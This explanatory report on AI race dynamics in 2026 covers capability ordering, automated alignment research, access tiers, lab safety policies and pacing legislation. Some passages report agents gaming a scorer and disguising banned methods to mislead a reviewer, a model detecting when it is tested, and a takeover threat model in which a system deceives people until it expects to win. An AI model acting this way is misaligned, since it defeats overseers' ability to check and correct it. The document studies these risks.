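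A company could release many such models while pacing the frontier, since releases needn't raise the highest level anyone has reached. METR's assessment is better evidence of whether a company is pacing the frontier. It suggests that in October, a month after Anthropic's chief executive asked the industry to slow down, the company's internal progress was still about twice as fast as before. OpenAI's releases don't show when its paused training resumed, because GPT-6.2 Astra may have finished much of its training before the September incident.

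## Uneven capabilities within one system

A company that doubles its pace of research speeds up progress on some capabilities more than others. Its models may learn to write software long before they can reliably set doses of medicine, while a rival's models with the same overall score may develop these abilities in the reverse order. An index that combines many tests doesn't show this order, which can affect what developers race for and how dangerous the race is.

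Some abilities help a developer build its next model, while others only help it sell the current one. Suppose a developer stops its other research for three months to improve its coding agent, and afterwards works 50 percent faster. Nine months after it started, it has caught up to where it would have been, because six months at the higher speed produce nine months of work. After two years it is seven and a half months ahead. Any developer that plans more than nine months ahead should therefore improve its coding agent first. The same reasoning applies to its rivals, so they would all race for the ability that speeds up research and leave the others for later.

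Developers also need revenue, which limits how far they can neglect what customers want. Anthropic's models have remained strong at software engineering, which is consistent with both a race to speed up research and demand from customers who pay well for coding, so it's weak evidence of the company's motive.

The order in which abilities improve also matters for the wider economy. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms in which each person and each machine has a profile of several abilities. The effect of better AI depends on which abilities improve and whether they cross particular thresholds. In this account, rapid gains in many fields have changed the economy relatively little partly because current systems are still fairly poor at coordinating.

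### Long tasks and unforgiving tasks

*The Task Frontier Race* (2026) is a formal model of two abilities that can advance separately. The paper appeared anonymously online in June and contains no empirical test, so trust in it should rest only on its assumptions and algebra, which readers can check.

In the model, each task has a horizon, *h*, and a fragility, *f*. The horizon measures how long a chain of dependent steps the task requires, and the fragility measures how little room it leaves for mistakes. A system has one capability for long tasks, *a*, and another for fragile tasks, *b*. Its chance of success is

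*L*(*a* − *h*) × *R*(*b* − *f*),

where *L* and *R* are probabilities that rise as the system's capability increases relative to the task's demands. Because the two probabilities multiply, strength in one ability can't fully make up for weakness in the other. A system with a 90 percent chance of coping with a task's length and a 20 percent chance of meeting its reliability requirement succeeds 18 percent of the time.

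A system that makes frequent errors can still complete a long task if it can notice its mistakes and try again. Suppose a job has 20 steps, and the system can plan a job of that length but gets each step right only 90 percent of the time. Without retries, it completes the job 12 percent of the time (0.9 to the power of 20). One retry per step raises this to 82 percent, and two raise it to 98 percent. Programming allows such retries because tests reveal errors and programmers can undo them. Setting a dose of medicine may involve only one step, but a system that gets it right 90 percent of the time, with no second try, gives one patient in ten a wrong dose that may harm them.

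This difference leads to "race inversion", the paper's term for when the better investment in one market is the worse one in another. Suppose two projects cost the same. Better tools and search would raise a system's capability for long tasks by 3 units and for fragile tasks by 1, while a more reliable base model would raise them by 1 and 3. The table gives invented values for one unit of each capability in two markets.

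| Market | Value of one unit for long tasks | Value of one unit for fragile tasks | Value of better tools | Value of a better base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 4 | 1 | 13 | 7 |
| Medical dosing | 1 | 4 | 7 | 13 |

If quality is measured on a single scale, the project that adds more quality is the better investment in both markets. One could try to keep the single scale by letting each project add a different amount of quality in each market, but this would reintroduce the second dimension.

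If the model is right, followers catch up unevenly. A cheap system can do well at programming because retries and good tools make up for a weaker base model, but a small gap in reliability still matters a great deal when mistakes are irreversible. The average four-month lag between open and closed models could therefore be shorter for programming and longer for running a power grid.

A leader's customers can also widen its lead, because their corrections become training data. Suppose rivals normally close 0.3 points of a 1-point gap in each period. If the leader's extra customers add 0.2 points to its capability, the gap shrinks to 0.9, but if they add 0.4, it grows to 1.1. Corrections are most useful in forgiving work such as programming, where people can see the mistakes. Leaders learn fastest from their customers in this kind of work, but followers also find it easiest to imitate the leaders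 there. The paper doesn't estimate which effect is larger.

*The Task Frontier Race* leaves out safety harms and the possibility that AI speeds up AI research. Research assistance is one of its examples of long but forgiving work, so including that effect would presumably strengthen the race for long tasks. Reliability in unforgiving settings could then fall further behind.

Existing measurements also cover long tasks better than those that require near-perfect reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the length of software task that an AI agent is expected to complete 50 or 80 percent of the time. Neither figure helps much with a job where one failure in a thousand is too many. The original estimates also came only from software and research tasks, as METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges. Drawing on a wider range of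 evidence, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes AI overtaking experts on many well-specified tasks between 2023 and 2026, while people kept a decisive advantage in reliability over long tasks.

### Help with alignment, before or after the danger

A system could become useful for alignment research before or after it becomes dangerous. Suppose AI becomes useful for this research at level 60 on a capability scale and dangerous at level 70, and the frontier rises by 10 points a year. Researchers then have a year of AI help before the danger begins. If the levels are reversed, they face a year of danger without that help.

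Researchers working with Anthropic have been testing whether current models are already useful for alignment research. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presented an agent that reduced safety failures such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, with little human involvement. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents study how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it, and reported that the agents outperformed human researchers. The motive for this work, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), is that AI models already help to develop their successors, so alignment research may need similar help to keep up.

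In a broader study that followed in August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten failures to reduce. These included deception, power seeking, invented facts and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method and used it to train a small open-weight model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks. The agents could see one another's results. They weren't allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model, and Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced the trained model's general abilities.

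According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and they still worked on larger models.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average.

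Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and improve their ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities. A trial run might have revealed the problem in time to fix it, and the agents had many. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which inflates it. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high.

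The size of the agents' lead over humans also depends on the human baseline. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, while six human proposals closed an average of 20 percent. But Anthropic reports that Claude's best method performed only 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

Cost may be the agents' clearest advantage. Each costs about $4 an hour to run, excluding the training hardware, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960. The human researchers earned $150 an hour, so eight hours of one person's work cost $1,200. Starting 30 of the agents' runs from a human idea didn't improve their results.

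One experiment came closer to the most important case, where a model aligns its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to align an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet's work closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released version of Opus. However, the score comes from the same kind of automated audit that Sonnet was trying to improve results on. The two models were also only 2 points apart on Epoch's index, or about seven weeks of progress at the usual rate, so the result is little evidence of how well a model could align a far more capable one.

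These are also the failures AI should be able to work on first, because an agent can use a benchmark to check whether a method has worked. Other alignment problems, such as finding information that a model has but doesn't reveal, depend on human judgment, and people might not notice an agent's errors. The study was originally titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but its later, narrower title describes the evidence better.

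Chen and colleagues also expect some failures to appear only during work that lasts for days. Experiments on these failures would be slow, so alignment might improve more slowly than capability. The outcome in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends on the speed of safety work relative to that of a racing firm. If that ratio starts at 0.5, and AI doubles the speed of capability research but makes safety research only 1.5 times as fast, the ratio falls to 0.375. The world would then become less prepared for each new level of capability, even though AI was helping with alignment.

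AI probably won't be able to help with alignment research much earlier than it speeds up capability research, since both depend on writing training code and running experiments. Whether that help arrives before danger depends on the kind of danger. By the time the August study appeared, Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests, but nobody had reported an AI system close to being able to overpower its developers.

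### Knowing when an attempt would fail

The order in which capabilities emerge could also determine whether people get a warning. In the debate about whether advanced AI systems would be aligned or misaligned together, one participant distinguished three abilities a misaligned system might have: taking over the world, deceiving people, and judging whether a takeover would succeed. If the system gains the last two before the first, it will behave well until it expects to win. Its first attempt will then probably succeed, with no earlier failed attempt to alert people.

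This argument holds even if all three abilities improve gradually, as long as the ability to take over comes last. Sailors planning a mutiny similarly have good reason to keep quiet until enough of the crew is on their side.

A critic replied that people would still notice smaller deceptions. If a system persuaded a chief executive to hand over a company's money, for example, the theft would come to light even though it had succeeded. People don't wait until they can take over the world before deceiving one another, and the critic saw no reason to expect AI to be different. The counterargument was that the company would try to recover the money and shut the system down, so a system with long-term plans would avoid such thefts too. This argument is weaker for a system that wants something quickly and doesn't care what happens to it afterwards.

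The critic's estimates show where the two sides agreed. Assuming no sudden jump in ability and no solution to the problem by then, the critic gave a 60 percent chance of an AI system deliberately doing enough damage to be huge news, but only a 20 percent chance of a failed takeover. Much of the remaining dispute was about whether the smaller incidents would make governments and companies much more careful.

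Agents in the August study attempted some small deceptions of this kind. A monitoring model found cheating in 39 of their 1,601 attempts. In 26, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans, for instance by disguising a banned method. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating, and the agents often described the cheating in their written reasoning.

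This supports the critic, because the systems tried to deceive before they could do it well. But Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and the count includes only the cheating the monitor catches. Margondai and colleagues write that people still have a decisive advantage in some abilities, including knowing the limits of their own knowledge. If that remains true, a misaligned system might misjudge its chances and fail visibly.

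The chance of such a mistake also depends on how alike the systems are. Suppose there are 100 misaligned systems, each with a 2 percent chance of attempting a takeover too early. The chance of a warning from at least one of them is 87 percent if their judgments are independent, but only 2 percent if they all make the same judgment. Shared blind spots make one system's failure informative about the others, but they can also make an early failure less likely.

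### One model at several levels of access

A developer can also choose how much of a model's ability to offer each customer. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. OpenAI gives only a small group access to the strongest cybersecurity functions of GPT-6 Astra, and the public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests.

Toh and Jain (2026) argue in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that debates about releasing AI confuse two decisions: how capable a system may become and who may use a given capability. The distinction also matters when comparing developers. Suppose developer A's model can complete 90 percent of a set of hacking tasks and developer B's can complete 70 percent, but A's public version refuses most of them and completes only 10 percent. A would lead in a test without safeguards, but B would be far ahead in a test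 of the public versions.

Testing the public version gives a better idea of what an ordinary customer could do with the model, while testing the unrestricted version gives a better idea of what the developer's staff could do, or a thief, or the model itself if it were misaligned. The unrestricted version is also a better guide to the developer's position in the race, since the company can use that version for its own research. A company can hide some of the capabilities of a model that is already on the market, although Fudenberg and Koh treat hidden capability as belonging to models that firms haven't deployed yet.

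Someone who counts products can also mistake a difference in safeguards for a difference in technology. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 may perform very differently on a hacking test, but that gap would reflect their safeguards rather than a step up the capability scale. They share any flaws the safeguards don't cover, so they aren't independent systems when it comes to the risk of misalignment.

Access levels matter much less for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it. Toh and Jain cite an experiment that removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. Another experiment removed a closed model's protections through its provider's own fine-tuning service. A provider can detect such an attack and withdraw access, but nobody can recall a downloaded copy.

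### Thresholds for each kind of danger

Some laws place models on something close to a single scale. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Regulators can apply that rule before anyone tests the model, but training compute is only a rough guide to capability, and it becomes less reliable as developers learn to do more with less computing power.

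Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use *capability thresholds*, levels of a dangerous capability at which they require stronger safeguards. Tests cover areas such as biology, chemistry, hacking, persuasion and a system's ability to copy itself. One system can therefore be above the threshold for hacking but below the one for biological weapons. A rival with the same general score might be the reverse, and then each developer would lead in one area and neither would be ahead overall.

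Toh and Jain turn this profile back into a single level to decide who should have access to a system. They propose three tiers, from open systems for learning to frontier systems for vetted organisations. A system goes into the strictest tier indicated by any of four criteria: its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field of use, and its intended purpose and safety record. Offering a powerful system to schools therefore wouldn't lower its tier. Autonomy runs from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, start other agents or change its own deployment. A system at level 3 or 4 moves toward the strictest tier even if its other capabilities are moderate.

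The rule is cautious, but a student who wanted help with algebra could lose access to a system because it was good at hacking. OpenAI's restriction on Astra's cybersecurity functions avoids this by limiting only the dangerous ability. The restriction works only if the safeguards can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. This is difficult in cybersecurity because finding a flaw to repair takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit.

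Developers might avoid the problem by not building the dangerous ability. Whether they can depends on whether abilities improve separately or together, and benchmark scores can't show which. Even a developer that could keep its model below the threshold for hacking might choose not to once its rivals' models had crossed it.

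## What each description implies for safety measures

People who accept the separate-systems picture will judge a safety measure mainly by which developer it helps, while those who accept the single-scale picture will judge it by whether it leaves more time, or gets more safety work done, before the frontier reaches a dangerous level. They would agree about a lot, but each group would support some measures that the other would want to prevent.

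The table compares nine measures. One is the *safety case*, a written argument that a system is safe enough to train or release. An assessor or a government can reject this argument.

| Measure | If developers build separate systems | If developers share one scale |
|---|---|---|
| Helping the more careful developer stay ahead | Helps, in proportion to how much safer its system is | Does nothing by itself, and harms if the help speeds up the frontier |
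| Protecting model weights | Helps to preserve a careful developer's lead | Helps less, because theft doesn't raise the frontier |
| Export controls | Help if the country they slow down would build the worse system | Help mainly by letting the leaders pause for longer |
| Publishing capability research | Harms, because it gives the lead away | Helps if everyone publishes and slows down, otherwise harms |
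| Merging projects | Helps if the careful developer ends up in charge | Removes a rival but pools the chips |
| One lab pausing alone | Harms if that lab is the careful one | Does little unless that lab is ahead |
| Caps on research compute | Help if they bind the reckless developers too | Help most when they cover everyone near the frontier |
| Safety cases | Help, especially at the developer likely to win | Help by holding the frontier back until safety work catches up |
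| Disclosing internal capabilities | Can harm, by showing rivals how close the race is | Helps developers keep to a common pace |

### Where the two pictures give opposite advice

In the earlier example with two developers, raising the careful one's chance of being first from 50 to 80 percent lowered the risk of disaster from 40 to 28 percent. But help usually takes the form of money, chips or lighter rules, which also make the first dangerous system arrive sooner. Suppose it arrives six months early, and the lost safety research makes each developer's system 5 percentage points riskier. If the systems differ as before, the overall risk is 33 percent, so backing the careful developer is still worthwhile. If they are alike, the help raises the risk from 40 to 45 percent.

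Publishing capability research could put the two developers level again, which would raise the risk from 28 percent back to 40 percent when their systems differ. But in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario where the world delays superintelligence until 2040, all AI research becomes public and dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. This makes sense because the plan also slows development internationally, so the companies that catch up don't push the frontier higher. In Gan's model, the labs slow down on their own once sharing has removed the reward for getting ahead. Without one of these two ways of slowing development, publication just speeds everyone up.

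Disclosing internal capabilities is harmful if competitors speed up when the race is close, as they do in Armstrong and colleagues' model. It helps if they hold back instead, which firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can do as long as each can see whether the other has pulled ahead. Developers might get the benefit without the harm if they first negotiated an agreed pace and then disclosed their capabilities only to an auditor, who would tell them whether everyone was keeping to it.

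In the earlier example, a careful developer that paused alone did harm when the systems differed and made no difference when they were alike. When systems are levels of one capability scale, pausing alone can help only if the developer is ahead, and it then delays the first dangerous system by at most the length of the developer's lead.

### Measures that depend on the details

Protecting a model's weights, the files that contain its parameters, is worthwhile under either description. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* says it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies, which would give it more access to frontier models than the US government has. If the race is between rival systems, theft could wipe out a careful developer's lead overnight. Theft is less alarming if the systems are levels on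 a single scale, but a thief can still remove the safeguards, and a leader with poor security can't safely pause to do safety work.

Export controls are an obvious choice for someone who fears a Chinese system more than an American one. Someone who worries about how capable the most advanced systems are gains nothing from slowing a follower that would have stayed behind anyway. For that person, the controls matter when the leaders stop, because they then determine how long a pause can last. 80,000 Hours also thinks that stronger controls would improve America's negotiating position if it ever wanted a treaty with China. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader waits for its rival only if the gap is small enough, so a very effective embargo might remove the leader's reason to wait.

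American policy on chips is unsettled. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Lawmakers now want to use the year-end defence bill to tighten the rules, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

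A merger between labs removes a rival, which slows the race in Gan's model, but it also creates a lab with more chips. By his formulas, if two of the three labs merged and the new lab still put half its compute into capability research, it would finish the takeoff in about 14 months instead of 18. Someone who sees the race as one between separate systems would care more about who ran the merged project.

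In the separate-systems picture, safety cases and caps on research compute both backfire if only careful developers accept them. If they cover everyone near the frontier, a cap slows development however far safety research has progressed, while a safety case holds back only the developers that can't show their systems are safe. Safety cases are therefore more targeted, if assessors can judge them. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested. If so, its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

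### Spending a four-month lead

Developers with similar technology can differ in how careful they are. Suppose developer A can build a system at the critical level today, and developer B will be able to do so in four months. Either system carries a 40 percent risk of disaster if built without further safety work. A is careful only in the sense that it is willing to delay building to do this work, and each month of the work removes a tenth of the remaining risk. B will build its system as soon as it can, without doing the work. Assume for now that the first system at the critical level determines the outcome.

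| Months A waits | Who gets there first | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 40% |
| 2 | A | 32% |
| 3 | A | 29% |
| 4 | Even chance | 33% |
| 5 | B | 40% |

If A builds at once, its lead makes it richer, but the risk is exactly what it would have been if B had won. Waiting three months lowers the risk by 11 points. Waiting a fourth month is worse than stopping at three because B may then build first, and waiting a fifth wastes all of A's safety work. A therefore has to know quite accurately how far behind B is.

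On a shared scale, B will reach the critical level too. If B's system can also cause a disaster and the two systems fail independently, the chance of at least one disaster is 64 percent if A doesn't wait and 57 percent if A waits three months. If A then gives B its safety methods, and B uses them, the chance falls to 50 percent. Sharing these methods reduces the risk slightly more than applying them to A's own system did.

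How A got its lead also matters. If A sped up, it brought the critical level four months closer, and waiting four months only cancels that out. Those months may still be more useful for safety than the ones lost earlier, because researchers can learn more from a more capable model. If A is ahead because better security or export controls slowed B down, the four months are extra time for safety work.

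The best open-weight models trail the best closed models by an average of four months. The leading companies seem to be closer to one another than that, so a company that waited alone for safety work might have only a few weeks before a rival caught up. If they all waited together, they could use most of the four months.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, and their colleagues propose extending America's lead over China to allow more time for managing risks. If pacing becomes necessary, they would set thresholds for when automated AI research becomes dangerous, and encourage companies that cross one to move resources away from the riskiest work. They aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks, so they recommend preparing for it rather than starting now. The thresholds are more important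 than the longer lead, because a longer lead doesn't give companies a new reason to stop.

### Should a careful lab stay at the frontier?

Dario Amodei argues that staying at the frontier gives Anthropic leverage over the industry's safety standards and lets it study how the most capable models fail. He also argues that somebody else will lead if Anthropic doesn't. The programmer Simon Willison describes a statement on open-weight models from the summer of 2026 in which Amodei warned that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than the United States.

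In September, Amodei promised outside evaluators a permanent place inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman responded by pledging that OpenAI would do the same. This is the best evidence of Anthropic's leverage, because a company far behind the frontier probably couldn't have drawn that response from its largest rival.

Critics reply that almost any developer can think of itself as the careful one, and in Tan's model that belief makes players hurry. If capability is a single scale, a careful leader still brings the world to each new level of danger. METR's October finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed lends some support to this criticism.

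*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes a related case against racing between countries. At most one country can win, and it may not be the United States. Fear that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage makes war more likely. Even the winner could lose control of the AI it built.

The leverage argument is reasonable for a lab that will actually use its lead to improve safety. Such a lab should be able to say in advance when it would stop, but the companies' own safety policies show how hard they find this.

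### What companies promise about their rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company requires as its models become more capable. It used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, but Version 3.0, in force since February 2026, drops the pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

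OpenAI changed its framework in 2025, and 80,000 Hours notes that the company might now relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The new framework allows this only if OpenAI announces that it is relaxing the requirements and judges that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 also said that the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

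Each clause can be defended on its own. A developer that paused without a lead would give first place to a rival under the separate-systems description, and wouldn't lower the capability frontier under the single-scale description. OpenAI's condition about overall risk relies on the single-scale description, because an additional dangerous system adds less danger when a similar one already exists.

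When several companies have such clauses, the least careful developer can release the others from their promises. Anthropic's condition may also rarely apply, because the lead has tended to change hands every few months. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader is willing to wait when the gap is small, whereas Anthropic's policy ties a pause to having a large lead. Anthropic doesn't trust its rival to stop as well, so it wants enough of a lead to stay ahead throughout the pause.

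A company could instead promise to slow down if its rivals did. The company would need a way to check what its rivals were doing, which is roughly what their employees asked for in July.

### Calls to pace the frontier

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The letter soon had more than 1,200 signatories, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic have both endorsed it (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

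The employees wanted the ability to slow down if necessary but didn't call for a pause. They wanted this ability because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Fudenberg and Koh describe a similar situation, in which firms would all prefer pacing but race because they expect the others to race.

The signatories disagree about what should follow. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing is extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would like the labs to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become excessive. The letter is therefore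 good evidence that many people inside the companies want a way to slow development, but much weaker evidence that they would agree on when to use it.

Altman has taken a similar position. In a podcast interview quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he suggested pacing development to allow "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels". He did not mention whose system would reach those levels.

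Amodei had made the same point about preparedness in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. His September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", was more urgent. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that he feared AI agents working together might seize the whole internet in the next six months to a year.

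The essay proposes three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, the industry would coordinate its pace, and countries would then cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the first, promising evaluators access comparable to its own employees', according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*. That commitment makes secret racing harder, so it could help the industry coordinate its pace, but it does not limit Anthropic's speed. Gan notes that Amodei wants developers to use the time they gain by slowing down to do safety research. This is the right use of a lead, if developers have one.

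Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He thinks the world should probably slow down now, until it has the security and governance to slow down more sharply later. The employees' letter would leave open whether to slow down now.

### The White House Accord

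President Trump describes AI as a race between separate systems. When asked in September whether the industry should slow down, he replied that America was ahead of China and added, "Whoever wins AI wins", according to Common Dreams. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is also a plan for winning a race. But two weeks after his September remark, he signed a safety agreement.

The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with him on 29 September. According to Gan, the Accord has four layers. Each company sets up internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and an internal team makes sure the controls work. An independent outside auditor evaluates the company, and an independent board committee oversees the results. The Accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't require companies to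 publish the audits. Its text leaves open whether the steps will become law over time.

None of this limits speed, so in Gan's model each lab still gains as much from hurrying. The audits could lead labs to do more safety work, but the labs would also race harder. When Gan raises every lab's safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its compute, capability research rises from 50 to 75 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent. Adding a common rule on speed to the same safety effort would lower it to 4 percent.

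Making safety research more productive has a similar effect. If it became 25 percent more productive, the probability would fall to 66 percent, rather than the 63 percent it would reach if the labs didn't speed up. They speed up because a month of delay removes less danger when takeoff is safer, which makes them less willing to wait.

The model probably exaggerates this response. The labs spend 25 percent of their compute on safety and 75 percent on capability research, which leaves none for customers. They lose no money by doing this only because the model gives them no revenue from customers during the takeoff. A real company that raised its safety budget would still have to pay its bills. Gan also doesn't model the audits themselves. A damning report might delay a release by causing bad publicity or worrying the board, even though the Accord has no penalty for going ahead.

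His main point doesn't depend on these details. A rule about how carefully companies work doesn't remove their reasons to hurry, even if the four layers become compulsory. The Accord is more useful in the separate-systems picture, where it could make whichever system comes first somewhat safer.

### The proposals of November 2026

California may be the first government to directly limit the speed of AI development. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would let the state cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The state would also set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

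In an emergency, officials could order a company to shut down a model immediately. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the order would take effect before any court reviewed it, though the developer could challenge it. Companies would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development and report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

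The cap would be a standby power that the state could use once automated AI research created a material risk of catastrophe. The report says, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." That line appears on AI Special Session's campaign page, *Newsom*, but the organisers want the cap now because they think it may be too late by the time the danger is clear. Fudenberg and Koh's model gives them some support, since in the model firms that stop above the safety threshold remain in danger until safety work catches up. Much depends on whether the compute disclosures would warn officials early enough. An immediate cap would also have drawbacks, including the loss of whatever automated research contributes to safety.

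The recommendations need the legislature's approval to become law, and legislators can propose bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January, as Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports.

The main bill in Washington is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would require independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments that grow with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An earlier draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, which Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* called its most controversial part.

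Trahan is rewriting the bill. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, and would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. At the start of December, Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes. Like the Accord, the bill as reported has no speed limit, but it would be compulsory and would let the government see the kind of research most likely to speed up the race.

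Anthropic has been circulating its own bill, which would let the government ask a federal judge to halt a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The draft bars other parts of the US government from suspending a model's development or internal use, CNA reports. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls the proposal reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. If AI systems are levels on a single capability scale, the bill's weakness is that a judge could act only after the frontier had reached a very dangerous level.

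The president could also veto any federal bill, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. 80,000 Hours thinks Congress might manage that only for a weakened bill. Public opinion is less of an obstacle, since 67 percent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 percent think it is advancing too slowly.

The AI Futures Project's plan is the most direct attempt to slow frontier AI development. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute, with an independent auditor checking the figures. The companies would then shift compute away from capability research. In one illustration, capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent of total compute, the share used to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, and other research, including safety, rises from 4 to 11 percent.

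Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Gan's formulas give a similar delay, with a cut from 64 to 15 percent lengthening takeoff from about 17 months to 25. But his model still gives a 52 percent probability of catastrophe at a common share of 10 percent and 66 percent at a share of 25 percent, so the probability under a 15 percent cap would fall between the two. Larsen and Dean agree that a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that year to set up something more durable.

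Whether the freed compute should go to customers is debatable. In Gan's paper on allocating compute, a regulator moves compute from customers to early safety research. Capability advances as fast as before, yet the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, about as far as with a 10 percent research cap. But that calculation leaves out competition. In Gan's racing model, labs offset part of any safety gain by speeding up, so a rule that moved compute into safety would work better combined with a cap.

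### Does pacing protect incumbents?

Most of the companies asking for a slowdown are in the lead, and critics have long suspected them of wanting to stay there. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha describes the charge that Amodei stirs up fear to protect his market position, and rejects it because she thinks he feels obliged to describe what he expects. But a proposal can shut out competitors even if the person making it is sincere.

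A uniform cap on the share of compute used for capability research would put a newcomer further behind an incumbent, in relative terms, if the newcomer had been devoting a larger share to research. Suppose an incumbent has 100 units of compute and puts half into capability research, while a newcomer has 40 units and puts in 90 percent. The newcomer does 36 units of research to the incumbent's 50, so it can hope to catch up by finding better methods. Under a 15 percent cap, the newcomer does 6 units to the incumbent's 15, so its research falls from 72 percent of the incumbent's to 40 percent.

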